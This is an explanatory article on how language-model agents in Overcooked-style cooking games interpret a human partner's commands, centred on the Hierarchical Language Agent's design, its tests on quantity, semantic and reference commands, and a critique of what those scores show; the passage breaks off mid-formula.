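# How language-model agents misread a human partner's commands in a cooking game

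## What does a human player ask of an AI partner in a cooking game?

Overcooked is a cooperative video game in which players share a kitchen and prepare dishes to order against the clock. The British studio Ghost Town Games released it in 2016, and AI researchers have built simplified versions to test how well a program works alongside a person. In some versions, the person can talk to the program. The AI player in these versions is a language agent, a program that uses a large language model (a system trained on large amounts of text) to interpret messages and choose actions. People in a hurry don't phrase their requests carefully. They say "one more" or complain that a soup is late, and the agent has to work out what to do and when to stop.

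The game suits this research because playing it is mostly cooperation. Phil Duncan, one of its two designers, told the British academy BAFTA that they wanted it to be about teamwork and coordination more than individual skill. Players score as a team, and there is usually more to do than one cook can manage in the time. Much of the difficulty is in dividing the work. *Implicitly Aligning Humans and Autonomous Agents through Shared Task Abstractions* (2025) points out that if only one soup is cooking, two players who each go to fetch a dish have wasted a trip. Players who divide the work well can still walk into each other.

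Players can't talk to each other in the standard research version of the game. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) reduces the game to a single recipe. Two players put three onions in a pot, let them cook for 20 time steps, put the soup in a dish and serve it, and both receive 20 points whichever of them did the work. In a competitive game, an opponent's mistake only helps a program that has planned for the worst, but when the reward is shared, a partner's mistake hurts both players. In the paper's small worked example, a program assumes its partner will take the best branch and aims for a joint payoff of 8, but the partner goes the other way and they get 1. The experiments supported this reasoning. Programs that had trained only with copies of themselves scored very well together and far worse with a model of human play,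 and the same pattern appeared, less strongly, with real people.

One kitchen scene in the paper shows how such a failure happens. The human stands near the dishes and a finished soup, while the AI player faces a pot that is not yet full. The best plan is for the human to add an onion and the AI player to deliver the soup, but the human will probably pick up a plate instead. A program designed for a partner who plays perfectly also goes for a plate, so nobody fills the pot.

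Two friends playing together could decide who does what by saying "I've got the soup", but players in the program cannot send messages. Their six actions are to move up, down, left or right, stay put, and interact with whatever they are facing. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) observe in *OvercookedV2* that agents in this version might not need to communicate, since each sees the whole kitchen. However, a player cannot see the other's plan. The game is still widely used. *NestRL* (2026) calls Overcooked a standard benchmark for human-AI cooperation, and *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) reports results on the five original kitchen layouts.

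### A kitchen with a chat window

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Powered Hierarchical Language Agent for Real-time Human-AI Coordination*, added the missing communication channel. Their version, built at Tsinghua University in China, pairs one human player with one AI player. The human can pause the game to type, or speak during play, and the AI player answers in text or speech. They also brought back much of the pressure of the commercial game. Players use three vegetables (onion, tomato and lettuce) and must chop each one with eight interactions at the chopping board before putting it in a pot. The menu has four soups with people's names.

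| Soup | Chopped ingredients | Order stays open | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice Soup | onion, lettuce | 60 seconds | 15 |
| Bob Soup | tomato, lettuce | 60 seconds | 15 |
| Cathy Soup | tomato, onion | 60 seconds | 15 |
| David Soup | onion, tomato, lettuce | 70 seconds | 20 |

A game lasts 100 seconds. Three orders are open at any time, and a new one appears whenever the players fill one or let it expire. The team loses 5 points when an order expires, so letting an Alice Soup expire leaves the players 20 points worse off than serving it. An Alice Soup takes six steps: chop the onion, chop the lettuce, combine them, cook, plate and serve. Cooking takes 15 seconds. If the finished soup then sits in the pot for 25 seconds, it burns and the pot catches fire, and someone has to spend 5 seconds with the extinguisher, plate the charred soup and throw it away. The AI player makes 2.5 moves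 a second by default, a rate chosen to resemble a person's. At that rate, the chopping for a David Soup takes nearly ten seconds, not counting any walking.

Liu and colleagues designed four maps for this kitchen. Ring is ring-shaped, and Bottleneck has a narrow point that encourages each player to keep to one area. Partition separates the two players completely, so neither can finish an order alone, and only the human can reach the serving counter. Quick keeps four orders open and raises the speed to 3.5 moves a second. *DPMT* (2025) reuses all of these maps except Partition in experiments with a later agent.

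An order is a dish on the game's list, with its time limit and reward, while a command is any message by which the human player wants the agent to do something, including hints and complaints. The instructions that Liu and colleagues wrote for their agent cover short jobs ("Chop 4 more"), standing jobs ("Keep chopping tomatoes"), questions about the orders, and remarks that call for no action, such as "Never mind".

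Some players ask their AI partner for nothing. Of the four participants whose replays Liu and colleagues show on the project's website, one stayed silent for the whole game, two typed and one spoke. They note that the game goes faster when people speak, while typing gives the human more time to think. Speech also introduced recognition errors, because they used a simple speech recogniser and people recorded in different surroundings. An agent in a spoken game may therefore respond to words the player didn't say, which is a separate problem from misunderstanding a command it received correctly.

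### "Chop 3 tomatoes", then "one more"

The paper opens with a human telling an AI player, "Chop 3 tomatoes." The AI player fetches and chops three tomatoes and reports, "I've chopped 3." The human then says, "one more," and the AI player should chop a fourth tomato.

For the agent, "Chop Tomato" is a macro action, a kitchen step made up of many small moves. The agent walks to the tomatoes, picks one up, sets it on a free board, chops it and puts the result on a counter. Each macro action yields one chopped tomato, so the agent has to repeat it and keep count to produce the number in the command. Liu and colleagues find three challenges in the exchange: the agent should start chopping at once, tell the human what it has done, and infer that "one more" refers to tomatoes. Their program, the Hierarchical Language Agent (HLA), splits these jobs among two language models (GPT-3.5 and the smaller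 Llama 2) and a script.

The agent's report helps make "one more" clear by adding to the common ground, which is what both partners know and know that they both know. After "I've chopped 3", the agent and the human both know the number, and each can count on the other knowing it. Suppose instead that the agent had stopped at two and sent no message, while the human, busy at the pot, assumed that all three were chopped. The human would say "one more" and expect four tomatoes in all. The agent would understand the words correctly and chop one more, but the kitchen would end up with three.

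People build common ground in other games too, and they repair it when it fails. In the dialogues analysed in *Characterizing Language Use in a Collaborative Situated Game* (2025), players settle on improvised names for unfamiliar objects and sequences of actions, and they get by with ambiguous spatial references. When they misunderstand each other, they ask for clarification or correct themselves. They also use gaze and actions to work out what a partner means. In a cooking game, if a player says "that one" while walking towards a pot, the movement helps show which pot they mean.

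### What "ambiguous" can mean

Liu and colleagues write that players' commands are often "semantically ambiguous" or too complex. In a kitchen, a command can be ambiguous in at least four ways, and an agent needs different things to deal with each.

A command can be ambiguous. "Please help me cook the last soup order", one of the commands in the paper's tests, could refer to the order at the end of the list or the order that will expire last. These can be different orders because David Soup orders stay open ten seconds longer than Alice Soup orders, so a David Soup order that appears five seconds before an Alice Soup order expires five seconds after it. An agent that notices both meanings can look for a reason to prefer one.

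Some commands are clear but incomplete. A player who says "Chop more vegetables" has not specified which vegetables or how many, and the agent cannot work this out from the wording alone. It has to choose a sensible amount based on the state of the kitchen and the open orders, or ask.

In an indirect request, the player states a fact or a feeling without saying what they want done. A player who says "Bob Soup is about to timeout!" wants the soup served, since the AI player already has the order list and the time left on each order. The remaining work depends on how far along the soup is. If it is ready in the pot, someone must plate and serve it, but if the tomato is still whole, it may be too late to save the order.

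Other expressions depend on what was said earlier. "One more please" means a tomato after "Chop 3 Tomatoes" and would mean an onion after "Chop 3 onions". Although the words are simple, an agent that keeps no record of the conversation can't tell which ingredient the player wants.

A single message can combine these problems. If the player says "Chop 2 Onions" and, some seconds later, "Chop it again," the agent needs the first command to know that "it" refers to onions. Even then, the agent could take "again" to mean one more onion or two.

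### Quantity, semantics and reference

The paper itself divides commands into three categories by what the agent has to get right. One category, quantity specification, covers commands with a definite number, such as "Chop 3 tomatoes". An agent makes a quantity error when it does an action the wrong number of times or carries on after reaching the number. Most of these commands are not ambiguous in any of the senses above. A person would find "Chop 3 tomatoes" clear, and the difficulty for an agent is counting and stopping.

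Semantic analysis covers commands whose wording doesn't make the player's wish plain. In the paper's example, a player says that the soup order is about to time out instead of directly saying "cook the soup". The test commands go well beyond such hints and include an exclusion ("Chop but except tomato and lettuce"), a nickname ("The green cabbage looks perfect!", meaning the lettuce) and a complaint ("Why are we always short of tomatoes?"). An agent makes a semantic error when it misses what the player wants from such a message.

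Commands in the ambiguous reference category contain words that the agent has to link to something else. For example, a player might ask for some chopped tomatoes and then say "one more". An agent makes a reference error when it links "it", "one", "again" or "the third order" to the wrong thing, or to nothing. Six of the ten test commands in this category follow up an earlier command. The other four, such as "Cook the second order now!", refer to the list of orders, so an agent could handle them with no memory of the conversation if it reads the list correctly.

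The categories overlap. "I need more onions" is classified under semantic analysis, as an indirect request, but it also lacks a number. An agent that correctly interprets it as a request for chopped onions still has to decide how many to chop.

Liu and colleagues say they drew the categories from common commands they had collected, which they present as the kind of thing people say when playing the original game. The paper does not report how they collected the commands, how many players were involved, or how often each kind of command came up, and it includes no transcripts. The categories are therefore good evidence of the sorts of thing a player might say, but they don't show whether hints are more common than numbers in a real kitchen. If the commands came from people playing with each other, they may also differ from what people say to an AI partner, since a player may well speak more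 plainly to a program than to a friend.

The thirty test commands are another step away from recorded speech, because the authors generated them, ten for each category. Some sound like a cook under pressure ("Come on! There is a cathy order!"). Others, such as "2 lettuces chop", look more like attempts to vary the wording.

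## How does a language agent turn a command into kitchen actions?

A language model that can work out what a player means is usually slow, and the game continues while it runs. Liu and colleagues therefore divided HLA's work by speed. The Slow Mind, which runs on GPT-3.5, interprets commands, writes the chat messages and determines when a command is complete. The Fast Mind, a compressed version of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, picks the next macro action. The Executor, an ordinary script, turns the macro action into moves. The design borrows the distinction that Daniel Kahneman and other psychologists draw between quick, intuitive thinking and slow deliberation.

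Suppose two orders are open, first an Alice Soup and then a David Soup, and the player types "Cook the first soup". The message goes to the Slow Mind and the Fast Mind at the same time.

### Rewriting the command as an intention

For each new command, GPT-3.5 receives a long prompt containing the kitchen rules, the recipes, the current orders, the last intention the agent satisfied and the player's new message. Its task is to restate the message in a simpler form. Here it returns "Cook Alice Soup", which HLA treats as the player's intention.

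The intention has to make sense on its own because it goes to a second model that doesn't receive the player's earlier messages. If the player says "one more" after "Chop 3 tomatoes", rewriting it as "Chop once" would be useless because that doesn't name the vegetable. The Slow Mind has to copy the vegetable from the last satisfied intention into the new one.

The prompt sorts messages into six types and gives a model answer for each.

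| Type of message | Example | What the Slow Mind should write |
|---|---|---|
| No specific demand | "Never mind", "Enough" | "None" |
| Short-term request | "Chop 4 more" | Chop the vegetable from the past intention 4 times |
| Meaning to be inferred | "The David Soup is about to timeout!" | "Serve David Soup once" |
| Long-term request | "Keep chopping tomatoes" | "Always keep chopping tomatoes, and don't stop" |
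| Question | "What is Alice Soup?" | The same question, word for word |
| Request to hear the orders | "Tell me the orders" | "What are the orders now?" |

Questions pass through unchanged because another stage of the Slow Mind answers them in the chat. "None" leaves the agent free to work on the orders, so "Enough" should make it stop what it was doing. Commands that need inference also include offers to divide the work. If the player says "I will cook the first order. Can you take charge of the rest?", the Slow Mind should name each remaining soup and write that the agent is to cook it once.

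The hint about the David Soup becomes an instruction to serve it, which is the last step of the recipe. If the tomato is still whole, the Fast Mind has to work back from serving to chopping. Its prompt helps by listing the steps for every soup in reverse order.

A player may also ask for a soup that is not on the list of orders. In that case, the prompt instructs GPT-3.5 to follow the player's request.

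This stage has less information than a person in the kitchen would. The full prompt includes the orders but no list of what is on the counters, so the Slow Mind interprets "Chop more vegetables" without knowing what the players have already chopped. It also runs only once per command. No later stage sends a misread command back, so the player has to notice the mistake and speak again.

### Acting on the raw words

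The Fast Mind starts before the intention is ready. Its prompt has a slot that first holds the player's words, then the intention once it arrives. After the Slow Mind judges the command complete, the slot holds the agent's latest chat message under the label "Your planning". If the agent has just told the player it will cook a Cathy Soup next, its prompt therefore includes that message when it chooses an action. Liu and colleagues intended this to keep the agent's actions consistent with its words.

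The rest of the prompt consists of the rules, the 21 macro actions and a record of the macro actions the agent has taken. It doesn't include the orders or the player's earlier commands, so the Fast Mind cannot identify which soup comes first from the raw words "Cook the first soup". It may still choose a sensible first step, such as "Chop Lettuce", because Alice Soup and David Soup both need onion and lettuce. With "one more", its only clue is the record of its own actions. If that record ends with three "Chop Tomato" actions, the Fast Mind will probably choose that action again.

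The prompt gives certain words in the slot a fixed effect. The model must never do what follows "Stop" or "Avoid", and must do only what follows "Focus", "Keep" or "Always". The long-term intention in the table, "Always keep chopping tomatoes, and don't stop", is worded clumsily because it includes the trigger words that the smaller model needs.

### Choosing a macro action

The Fast Mind scores candidate actions instead of writing a free answer. Its prompt ends in an unfinished list, such as "My actions are: Chop Lettuce", with a blank for the next entry. According to Liu and colleagues, the program tries each candidate macro action in the blank and records the probability that Llama 2 assigns to it. The candidates include only actions that the agent could carry out immediately. "Plate Alice Soup", for example, requires a cooked Alice Soup and a plate, both within reach.

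Probability alone would make a poor cook. Liu and colleagues found that Llama 2 followed clear commands well but often chose bad actions when it had no command to follow. They therefore added a second term, which favours actions that help fill orders:

log U(a|s) ∝ log P_LLM(a|s) + αV(a|s)

In this rule, a is a macro action and s is the current state of the kitchen. P_LLM(a|s) is the probability that Llama 2 gives to the action as the next entry in its list. The content of the player's command affects the rule only through this probability, which depends on the words in the prompt.

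V(a|s) is the value of the action for the team's score, and Liu and colleagues set it by hand. Chopping is worth 0.5 if an order needs the vegetable and 0 if none does. Mixing the ingredients for an ordered soup is worth 0.52, and cooking it is worth 0.54. Plating is worth 0.56 to 1 and serving 0.58 to 1, with higher values as a soup gets closer to burning or an order gets closer to expiring. Putting out a fire and throwing away a charred soup are always worth 0.6. The small differences between the values slightly favor actions that bring a soup closer to being served. The value is 0 for a soup that nobody ordered.

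The weight α sets how much V counts. It is smaller while a command is unfinished and larger once the Slow Mind judges it complete. The paper does not give values for α.

U(a|s) is the agent's preference for the action, and the agent takes the action with the highest U. The unstated constant behind the ∝ sign doesn't affect the choice, because the agent only compares actions. Written without logarithms, the rule multiplies the model's probability by e raised to the power αV, so an action with a value of 0 keeps its original probability and every useful action's probability increases.

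In this example, a player says "Cook Bob Soup" when the only open order that matters is for an Alice Soup. The ingredients for both soups are mixed and a pot is free. The V figures below come from the paper, but the probabilities and the two values of α are invented for illustration.

| Situation | Macro action | P_LLM | V | α | log P_LLM + αV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command unfinished | Cook Bob Soup | 0.60 | 0 | 1 | −0.51 |
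| Command unfinished | Cook Alice Soup | 0.10 | 0.54 | 1 | −1.76 |
| Command judged complete | Cook Bob Soup | 0.40 | 0 | 5 | −0.92 |
| Command judged complete | Cook Alice Soup | 0.20 | 0.54 | 5 | 1.09 |

While the command is unfinished, the agent cooks the Bob Soup even though the team will earn nothing for it. The order multiplies the chances of the Alice Soup by only about 1.7, which is too little because the Alice Soup was six times less likely than the Bob Soup before the order was counted. If α had been above about 3.3, the agent would have cooked the Alice Soup despite the player's command.

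Once the Bob Soup is cooking and the Slow Mind has judged the command complete, the slot in the prompt changes and α increases. In the example, Llama 2 still rates Bob Soup higher, as it might after several actions related to that soup. But the order now multiplies the chances of the Alice Soup by about 15, so the agent chooses it. If α had stayed at 1, the last two scores would have been −0.92 and −1.07, and the agent would have cooked a second Bob Soup.

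If the human commands a Bob Soup that nobody ordered, and the open orders call for no tomatoes, chopping a tomato for it has a value of 0, as do mixing and cooking later on. The command therefore has to outweigh the other options at each step.

### From macro action to moves

When the Fast Mind chooses an action such as "Chop Lettuce", a script called the Executor plans the route with breadth-first search. This method checks every square one move away, then every square two moves away, and so on until it reaches the target, so the first route it finds is a shortest one. The Executor keeps track of the kitchen as the agent moves and clears a space if the action needs one. Liu and colleagues also wrote it to get in the human's way as little as possible.

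Some macro actions become impossible halfway through, such as when a soup overcooks while the agent is on its way to plate it. The Executor then reports a failure, and the Fast Mind has to choose again.

In HLA, the Executor chooses which direction the agent walks, and neither language model does. When Liu and colleagues removed the Executor and had Llama 2 choose each move, the agent got stuck beside the tomatoes and kept trying to go left.

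### Ending the command

While a command is open, the Slow Mind repeatedly runs a second prompt containing the intention, the orders with their remaining time, the items in the kitchen and the agent's actions since the command. To save space, consecutive identical actions appear as one entry with a count. GPT-3.5 first summarises the actions that served the request, then writes a chat message to the player, and finally answers "Yes" or "No" to whether the agent has fulfilled the request.

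In the paper's example, the intention is "Cook Alice Soup once" and the agent has chopped some lettuce. GPT-3.5 writes that it has not cooked the soup yet, tells the player that it will, and answers "No".

A "Yes" clears the intention, moves the Fast Mind on to the chat message and raises α. Questions and messages without a demand get a "Yes" immediately. Short-term requests get one once the agent has done everything the player asked for. A long-term request such as "Keep chopping tomatoes" never gets a "Yes", so the agent should carry on until the player says something else.

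A command can be complete before the order is. "Cook Alice Soup" is complete once the soup is in the pot, but the team earns its 15 points only when someone serves it. After the "Yes", V is the main influence that leads the agent to plate and serve the soup, along with any plan in its latest chat message.

### Speed, and the price of starting early

Liu and colleagues measured the delay by sending each agent fifteen messages, 20 seconds apart, during a game. The messages ranged from "Chop 3 Lettuce" to "Aba Aba. Chop 1 potato", which names a vegetable that the kitchen doesn't have. HLA took 1.07 seconds on average to produce a macro action, compared with 2.30 seconds for an agent with only the fast model and 4.16 seconds for one with only the slow model. At the default pace of 2.5 moves a second, HLA's delay was equal to nearly three moves and the slow-only agent's to about ten.

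The fast model, Llama 2, was slower alone than inside HLA. Without the Slow Mind, it had to write the chat messages as well as choose the actions, so the gain in speed comes partly from giving the small model less to do.

HLA's delay per move was 0.08 seconds, compared with 0.28 seconds for the fast model alone. Liu and colleagues call this difference an order of magnitude, but it is a factor of three and a half. For agents with an Executor, they divided the delay before the first macro action by the number of moves in that action. The agent without an Executor had to consult its language model before every move, which took 0.71 seconds each time, longer than the 0.4 seconds the game's pace allows.

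The selection rule needs a model whose probabilities the program can read. GPT-3.5, the slow model, did not make them available, so the slow-only agent chose its actions without V. When Liu and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write out its own estimate of each action's probability, the delay grew from 4.16 to 6.23 seconds and the agent played worse.

HLA took 1.07 seconds to respond to the player's raw words. In the same test, the Slow Mind took 0.74 seconds to produce an intention and the Fast Mind took 1.00 second to choose an action. If the Fast Mind had waited for the intention, the two steps together would have taken about 1.7 seconds. Starting early therefore saved roughly two thirds of a second, which is less than the time it takes to make two moves.

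The drawback is that the agent sometimes starts the wrong job. Liu and colleagues measured how often this happened in a study with 60 volunteers, who first played practice games with each agent and then one game each for the highest score they could get. The Fast Mind's immediate action matched the one it chose from the intention in 87.8% of cases in the practice phase and 84.1% in the competition phase. So about one immediate action in eight, and later one in six, differed from what the interpreted command called for. The paper does not describe what happens to a macro action already under way when the intention calls for a different one.

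These rates measure agreement between two stages of the same agent, so a case counts as a match even if the Slow Mind misreads a command and the Fast Mind chooses the same wrong action. The rates also cover everything the volunteers said, with no breakdown by type of command. An agent will score well when most commands are as explicit as "Chop 3 tomatoes", even if it does badly on hints, so the averages cannot show how safe it is to act early on an ambiguous message.

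The network connection also affected the delay, because GPT-3.5 ran on a remote server. In the competition phase, HLA's overall delay averaged 0.97 seconds, compared with 3.03 seconds for the fast model alone and 6.90 for the slow one. In the practice phase, it averaged 1.88 seconds with a standard deviation of 7.55, so some waits must have been very long. These timings reflect the models and connections of 2023.

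### Later agents

Researchers have since kept the split between slow and fast parts but disagreed about what the fast part should be. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Leveraging Dual Process Theory in Language Agent Framework* that a small language model is the wrong choice. They had a range of models play a harder version of Overcooked alone. Models with fewer than 20 billion parameters answered quickly but often scored almost no points per macro action. A finite-state machine, a set of fixed rules for moving from one situation to the next, beat every language model they tried.

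Their own agent therefore uses such a machine in place of a Fast Mind. A large model monitors the game and occasionally writes code that changes the machine's rules. Between changes, the machine keeps the agent working. The criticism applies only partly to HLA, because V and the Slow Mind guide its 13-billion-parameter model, while the models in this test ran without such guidance.

*DPMT* also uses a small language model, a 13-billion-parameter Llama, to pick the most probable macro action, but describes no hand-set value. A larger model infers what the human knows and intends from the human's movements. Players gave no commands in these experiments. The agent averaged 121 points on the Ring map and 101 on Bottleneck, compared with 99 and 60 for HLA. The small model evidently depended on the larger model's inferences about the partner, since without them the agent's scores fell to 44 and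 23.

HLA's Fast Mind can act on the player's raw words immediately, but the Slow Mind doesn't help interpret them until it has worked out the player's intention. In *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025) let the fast model read the slow model's unfinished reasoning. They tested this on Overcooked and two other games, and controlled time pressure by setting how much text could be generated before the game advanced. From the lowest pressure to the highest, the slow model's average score when working alone fell from 0.92 to 0.05, where 1 is the best possible, while the combined agent's fell from 0.90 to 0.58. The partner in Overcooked was a script that gave no commands, so the result concerns planning under time pressure. It is not yet known whether unfinished reasoning would also help with a phrase like "one more", since an early guess about which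 vegetable the player means might be wrong.

### Where an error can enter

A command passes through several stages in HLA, and each can go wrong even when the others work.

- Interpretation: the Slow Mind may write the wrong intention. Liu and colleagues traced every semantic and reference command that HLA failed in their tests to the Slow Mind. After "Cook 2 cathy soup", for instance, it rewrote "Can you do it again?" as "None".
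- Memory: the prompt keeps only the last satisfied intention, so a follow-up to anything earlier has nothing to refer to. A mistake in that one entry can also spoil the next command.
- Action choice: the Fast Mind may choose badly even when the intention is right. When Liu and colleagues supplied the correct reading of "Can you do it again?", it still carried out unnecessary steps before the second Cathy Soup and ran out of time.
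- Completion check: the agent may drop a command too early or hold on to it too long. The fast-only agent had no such check and simply treated a command as complete after nine macro actions. In a game that Liu and colleagues show on their website, it announced that a Bob Soup was almost ready after the team had already served it.
- Delay: the right action may come too late. The slow-only agent followed a request for a particular soup well enough, but it often reacted so slowly that the food burned.

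## How were the three kinds of error tested, and what were the scores?

Liu and colleagues tested their agents on thirty commands, ten in each category, and ran every command five times on the Quick map. An agent passed a command if it succeeded in at least three of the five attempts within 60 seconds. They recorded the average time of the successful attempts for each passed command and the full 60 seconds for each failed one.

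A script sent the human's commands. In the test games that Liu and colleagues show on their website, it sends most commands at the start. For a follow-up such as "Chop it again", it sends "Chop 2 Onions" first and the follow-up ten seconds later. The timing is the same for every agent, but a slow agent may still be chopping the first two onions when the second message arrives.

The paper gives a time limit but no other criterion for a successful attempt. This matters little for "Chop 1 Onion", but "I need more onions" and "Cut more!" contain no number, so somebody had to decide how many vegetables were enough. It is also unclear whether an agent failed "Please chop 3 onions" if it chopped a fourth. If it didn't fail, a pass shows only that the agent chopped at least three.

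### Food that nobody ordered

Liu and colleagues fixed the list of orders for each test, because an agent that ignores the player will still chop tomatoes if the open orders call for them, and a tester could mistake this for obedience. For 26 of the 30 commands, no open order needed the food that the player asked for.

Because the menu has only four soups, this rule largely determines the open orders. Bob Soup is the only soup without onion, so when the scripted command is for onions, every open order must be for Bob Soup. Likewise, every order must be for Alice Soup when the command is for tomatoes, and for Cathy Soup when it is for lettuce. The test is demanding because HLA's selection rule favours vegetables that an open order needs, which steers the agent away from the command.

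The hints "Bob Soup is about to timeout!" and "Come on! There is a cathy order!" are among the 26, so by the paper's account the script sent them when no such order was open. A person who checked the list of orders might conclude that the player had made a mistake. To pass, an agent has to treat the hint as a request for the soup anyway, as HLA's prompt instructs. These commands therefore test whether an agent responds to the wording of a hint, but not whether it can check the hint against the state of the kitchen.

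The four exceptions are the commands that refer to the order list, such as "Cook the second order now!" The requested soup is always on the list, so an agent that just works through the orders could cook it within the minute by accident.

### Three agents with a part missing

Liu and colleagues compared HLA with three agents, each built by removing one of its parts.

In the slow-only agent, GPT-3.5 does everything except the walking. It interprets the command, writes the chat message, checks for completion and then picks a macro action from a list of available ones. If it names an action that isn't possible, it has to try again. In the fast-only agent, Llama 2 does all of this without a separate interpretation step, so its prompt also includes the orders, the items in the kitchen and the player's previous command. The no-Executor agent keeps both language models, but Llama 2 has to choose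 every move from a list of positions.

The table gives each agent's success rate, with the average completion time in brackets.

| Agent | Quantity | Semantic | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLA | 1.00 (13.30 s) | 0.90 (17.13 s) | 0.70 (27.78 s) |
| Slow-only | 0.40 (47.14 s) | 0.60 (40.20 s) | 0.70 (39.57 s) |
| Fast-only | 0.60 (40.01 s) | 0.60 (32.67 s) | 0.30 (50.16 s) |
| No Executor | 0.00 (60.00 s) | 0.00 (60.00 s) | 0.00 (60.00 s) |

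The no-Executor agent, which scored the zeros in the last row, has the same Slow Mind as HLA. It presumably understood "Chop 1 Onion" just as well, but it couldn't walk to the onions. The success rates in this test measure the whole process from receiving the message to chopping the vegetable, so an agent may fail even when it interprets the command correctly.

The website shows one run of six of the commands, with a time for each agent that succeeded. The no-Executor agent failed them all.

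| Command | HLA | Slow-only | Fast-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| "3 chopped tomatoes please" | 42.9 s | failed | failed |
| "2 lettuces chop" | 19.7 s | 39.3 s | failed |
| "Chop but except tomato and lettuce" | 10.1 s | 12.7 s | 17.5 s |
| "Oh god, I forget the alice soup order" | 25.3 s | 40.7 s | failed |
| "Chop 2 Onions", then "Chop it again" | 17.3 s | 31.3 s | 24.3 s |
| "The third soup order should be cooked" | 37.5 s | 51.3 s | failed |

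HLA took more than three times as long to chop the three tomatoes as it did on average for quantity commands, so its times must have varied a good deal, either between commands or between attempts at the same command. The paper doesn't give a result for each command, so it is hard to tell which.

### How long did the passed commands take?

HLA's average time roughly doubles between quantity and reference commands, from 13.30 to 27.78 seconds. Most of the increase comes from failed commands, which are each entered as 60 seconds, so it doesn't show that HLA needs longer to work out what "it" or "again" means. The total time HLA spent on the commands it passed is ten times the average, minus 60 seconds for each failure.

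| Category | Total for ten commands | Entered for failures | Left for passed commands | Average per passed command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | 133.0 s | 0 s | 133.0 s ÷ 10 | 13.3 s |
| Semantic | 171.3 s | 60 s | 111.3 s ÷ 9 | 12.4 s |
| Reference | 277.8 s | 180 s | 97.8 s ÷ 7 | 14.0 s |

When HLA passed a reference command, it did so about as quickly as it passed a quantity command. The commands it failed may have been the hardest, so the corrected averages may make HLA look slightly too fast on reference commands. Even so, there is no sign in these averages that HLA hesitated over ambiguous words.

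### Does the quantity score measure counting?

The slow-only agent matches HLA on reference commands, at 0.70, but scores only 0.40 on quantity commands. It is hard to believe that GPT-3.5 could work out what "Cook it again!" referred to but not understand "Chop two onions", especially as HLA uses the same model to interpret commands and passed all ten quantity commands.

The slow-only agent's delay doesn't seem long enough to explain six failures, although Liu and colleagues blame it for them. The quantity commands the agent passed took 27.9 seconds on average, about twice as long as HLA's. But in the separate latency test, it needed 0.90 seconds to interpret a message and 2.87 seconds for each round of chatting, checking and choosing an action. For three onions, that adds up to about ten seconds of waiting, which leaves about fifty seconds for the chopping.

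The differences between categories also suggest that something besides speed affected the scores. Nine of the ten quantity commands are for one, two or three chopped vegetables, which take at most three macro actions. Seven of the ten reference commands are for soup, which takes at least four. If delay were the slow-only agent's only problem, it should have done worse on the soups, but it did better.

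GPT-3.5's prompt may explain this. The prompt for choosing actions includes an instruction to try to "serve, plate and cook soup when possible". This would help with a command to cook something but could distract the agent from a command to chop onions that no soup needs. Liu and colleagues didn't test this explanation. Whether or not it is correct, the quantity score depends on speed and the choice of actions as well as on counting, so 0.40 is poor evidence that GPT-3.5 misread numbers.

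The slow-only variant in which GPT-3.5 estimated its own action probabilities also shows that an agent can lose most of its reference score without getting worse at working out what "it" means. This variant chose actions differently but interpreted commands in the same way. Its quantity score stayed at 0.40, but its semantic score fell from 0.60 to 0.30 and its reference score from 0.70 to 0.20. The agent had become slower, and HLA's hand-set values now drew it towards the orders.

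The categories also overlap. "One more please" counts as a reference command, but an agent has to get both the vegetable and the number right. If it chopped two more tomatoes, it would make a quantity error but lose a point on its reference score. The scores therefore show which commands an agent failed, but not how often it made each kind of error.

### Removing stages and swapping models

Liu and colleagues also changed parts of HLA itself. In one variant, they removed the interpretation stage, so that the player's raw words served as the intention. In another, they used a single prompt to interpret the command, chat and check for completion. They then replaced the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 in the Fast Mind with the 7-billion version, and GPT-3.5 in the Slow Mind with the 70-billion version of Llama 2.

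| Version of HLA | Quantity | Semantic | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full HLA | 1.00 (13.30 s) | 0.90 (17.13 s) | 0.70 (27.78 s) |
| No interpretation stage | 0.80 (22.42 s) | 0.80 (22.14 s) | 0.60 (40.50 s) |
| One-stage Slow Mind | 0.50 (35.13 s) | 0.50 (36.90 s) | 0.50 (44.36 s) |
| Fast Mind with Llama 2 7B | 1.00 (14.71 s) | 0.70 (24.12 s) | 0.70 (26.95 s) |
| Slow Mind with Llama 2 70B | 0.50 (37.14 s) | 0.40 (38.04 s) | 0.40 (44.98 s) |

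Without the interpretation stage, HLA passed two fewer quantity commands and one fewer in each of the other categories. This is unexpected, because the stage is designed for unclear commands and its removal ought to hurt most on semantic and reference commands. Liu and colleagues write that the variant did worse "particularly on ambiguous commands", which the completion times support better than the success rates do. The reference commands it passed took 27.5 seconds, compared with 14.0 for the full agent, while the passed quantity and semantic commands took about as long as before. The agent could often find the right action without an explicit intention, but it took about twice as long with words like "again".

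Some of the fast-only agent's failures on reference, where it scored 0.30, probably came from its lack of a completion check and separate chat messages. Liu and colleagues cite that score as a sign of how much the Slow Mind's interpretation matters, but an agent with a Slow Mind and no interpretation stage scored 0.60.

The one-stage Slow Mind did worse than having no interpretation stage. Liu and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 had too many tasks at once, which made it less accurate and slower. The times support the claim about accuracy more than the claim about speed. The five quantity commands that the one-stage version passed took 10.3 seconds on average, less than the full agent averaged on the ten it passed. Those five may have been the easiest, but the 35-second average in the table comes mainly from the failures.

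Swapping the model in the Slow Mind hurt performance far more than swapping the one in the Fast Mind. With a smaller model in the Fast Mind, the agent failed two more semantic commands but did no worse on the other kinds, and it chose actions faster. With Llama 2 70B in the Slow Mind, the agent failed half of the quantity commands, although its response times hardly changed, so speed can't explain the drop. Some of the drop may come from the completion check, since the same model has to judge when three onions are done, but the paper doesn't break down this variant's failures.

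### How much can ten commands show?

Each command is worth a tenth of a category's score, so many of the differences in the tables rest on one or two commands. A Wilson interval, a standard way to express the uncertainty in a proportion from a small sample, shows how wide the range is. For a success rate p in n trials, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it runs from the lower to the upper value of

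(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

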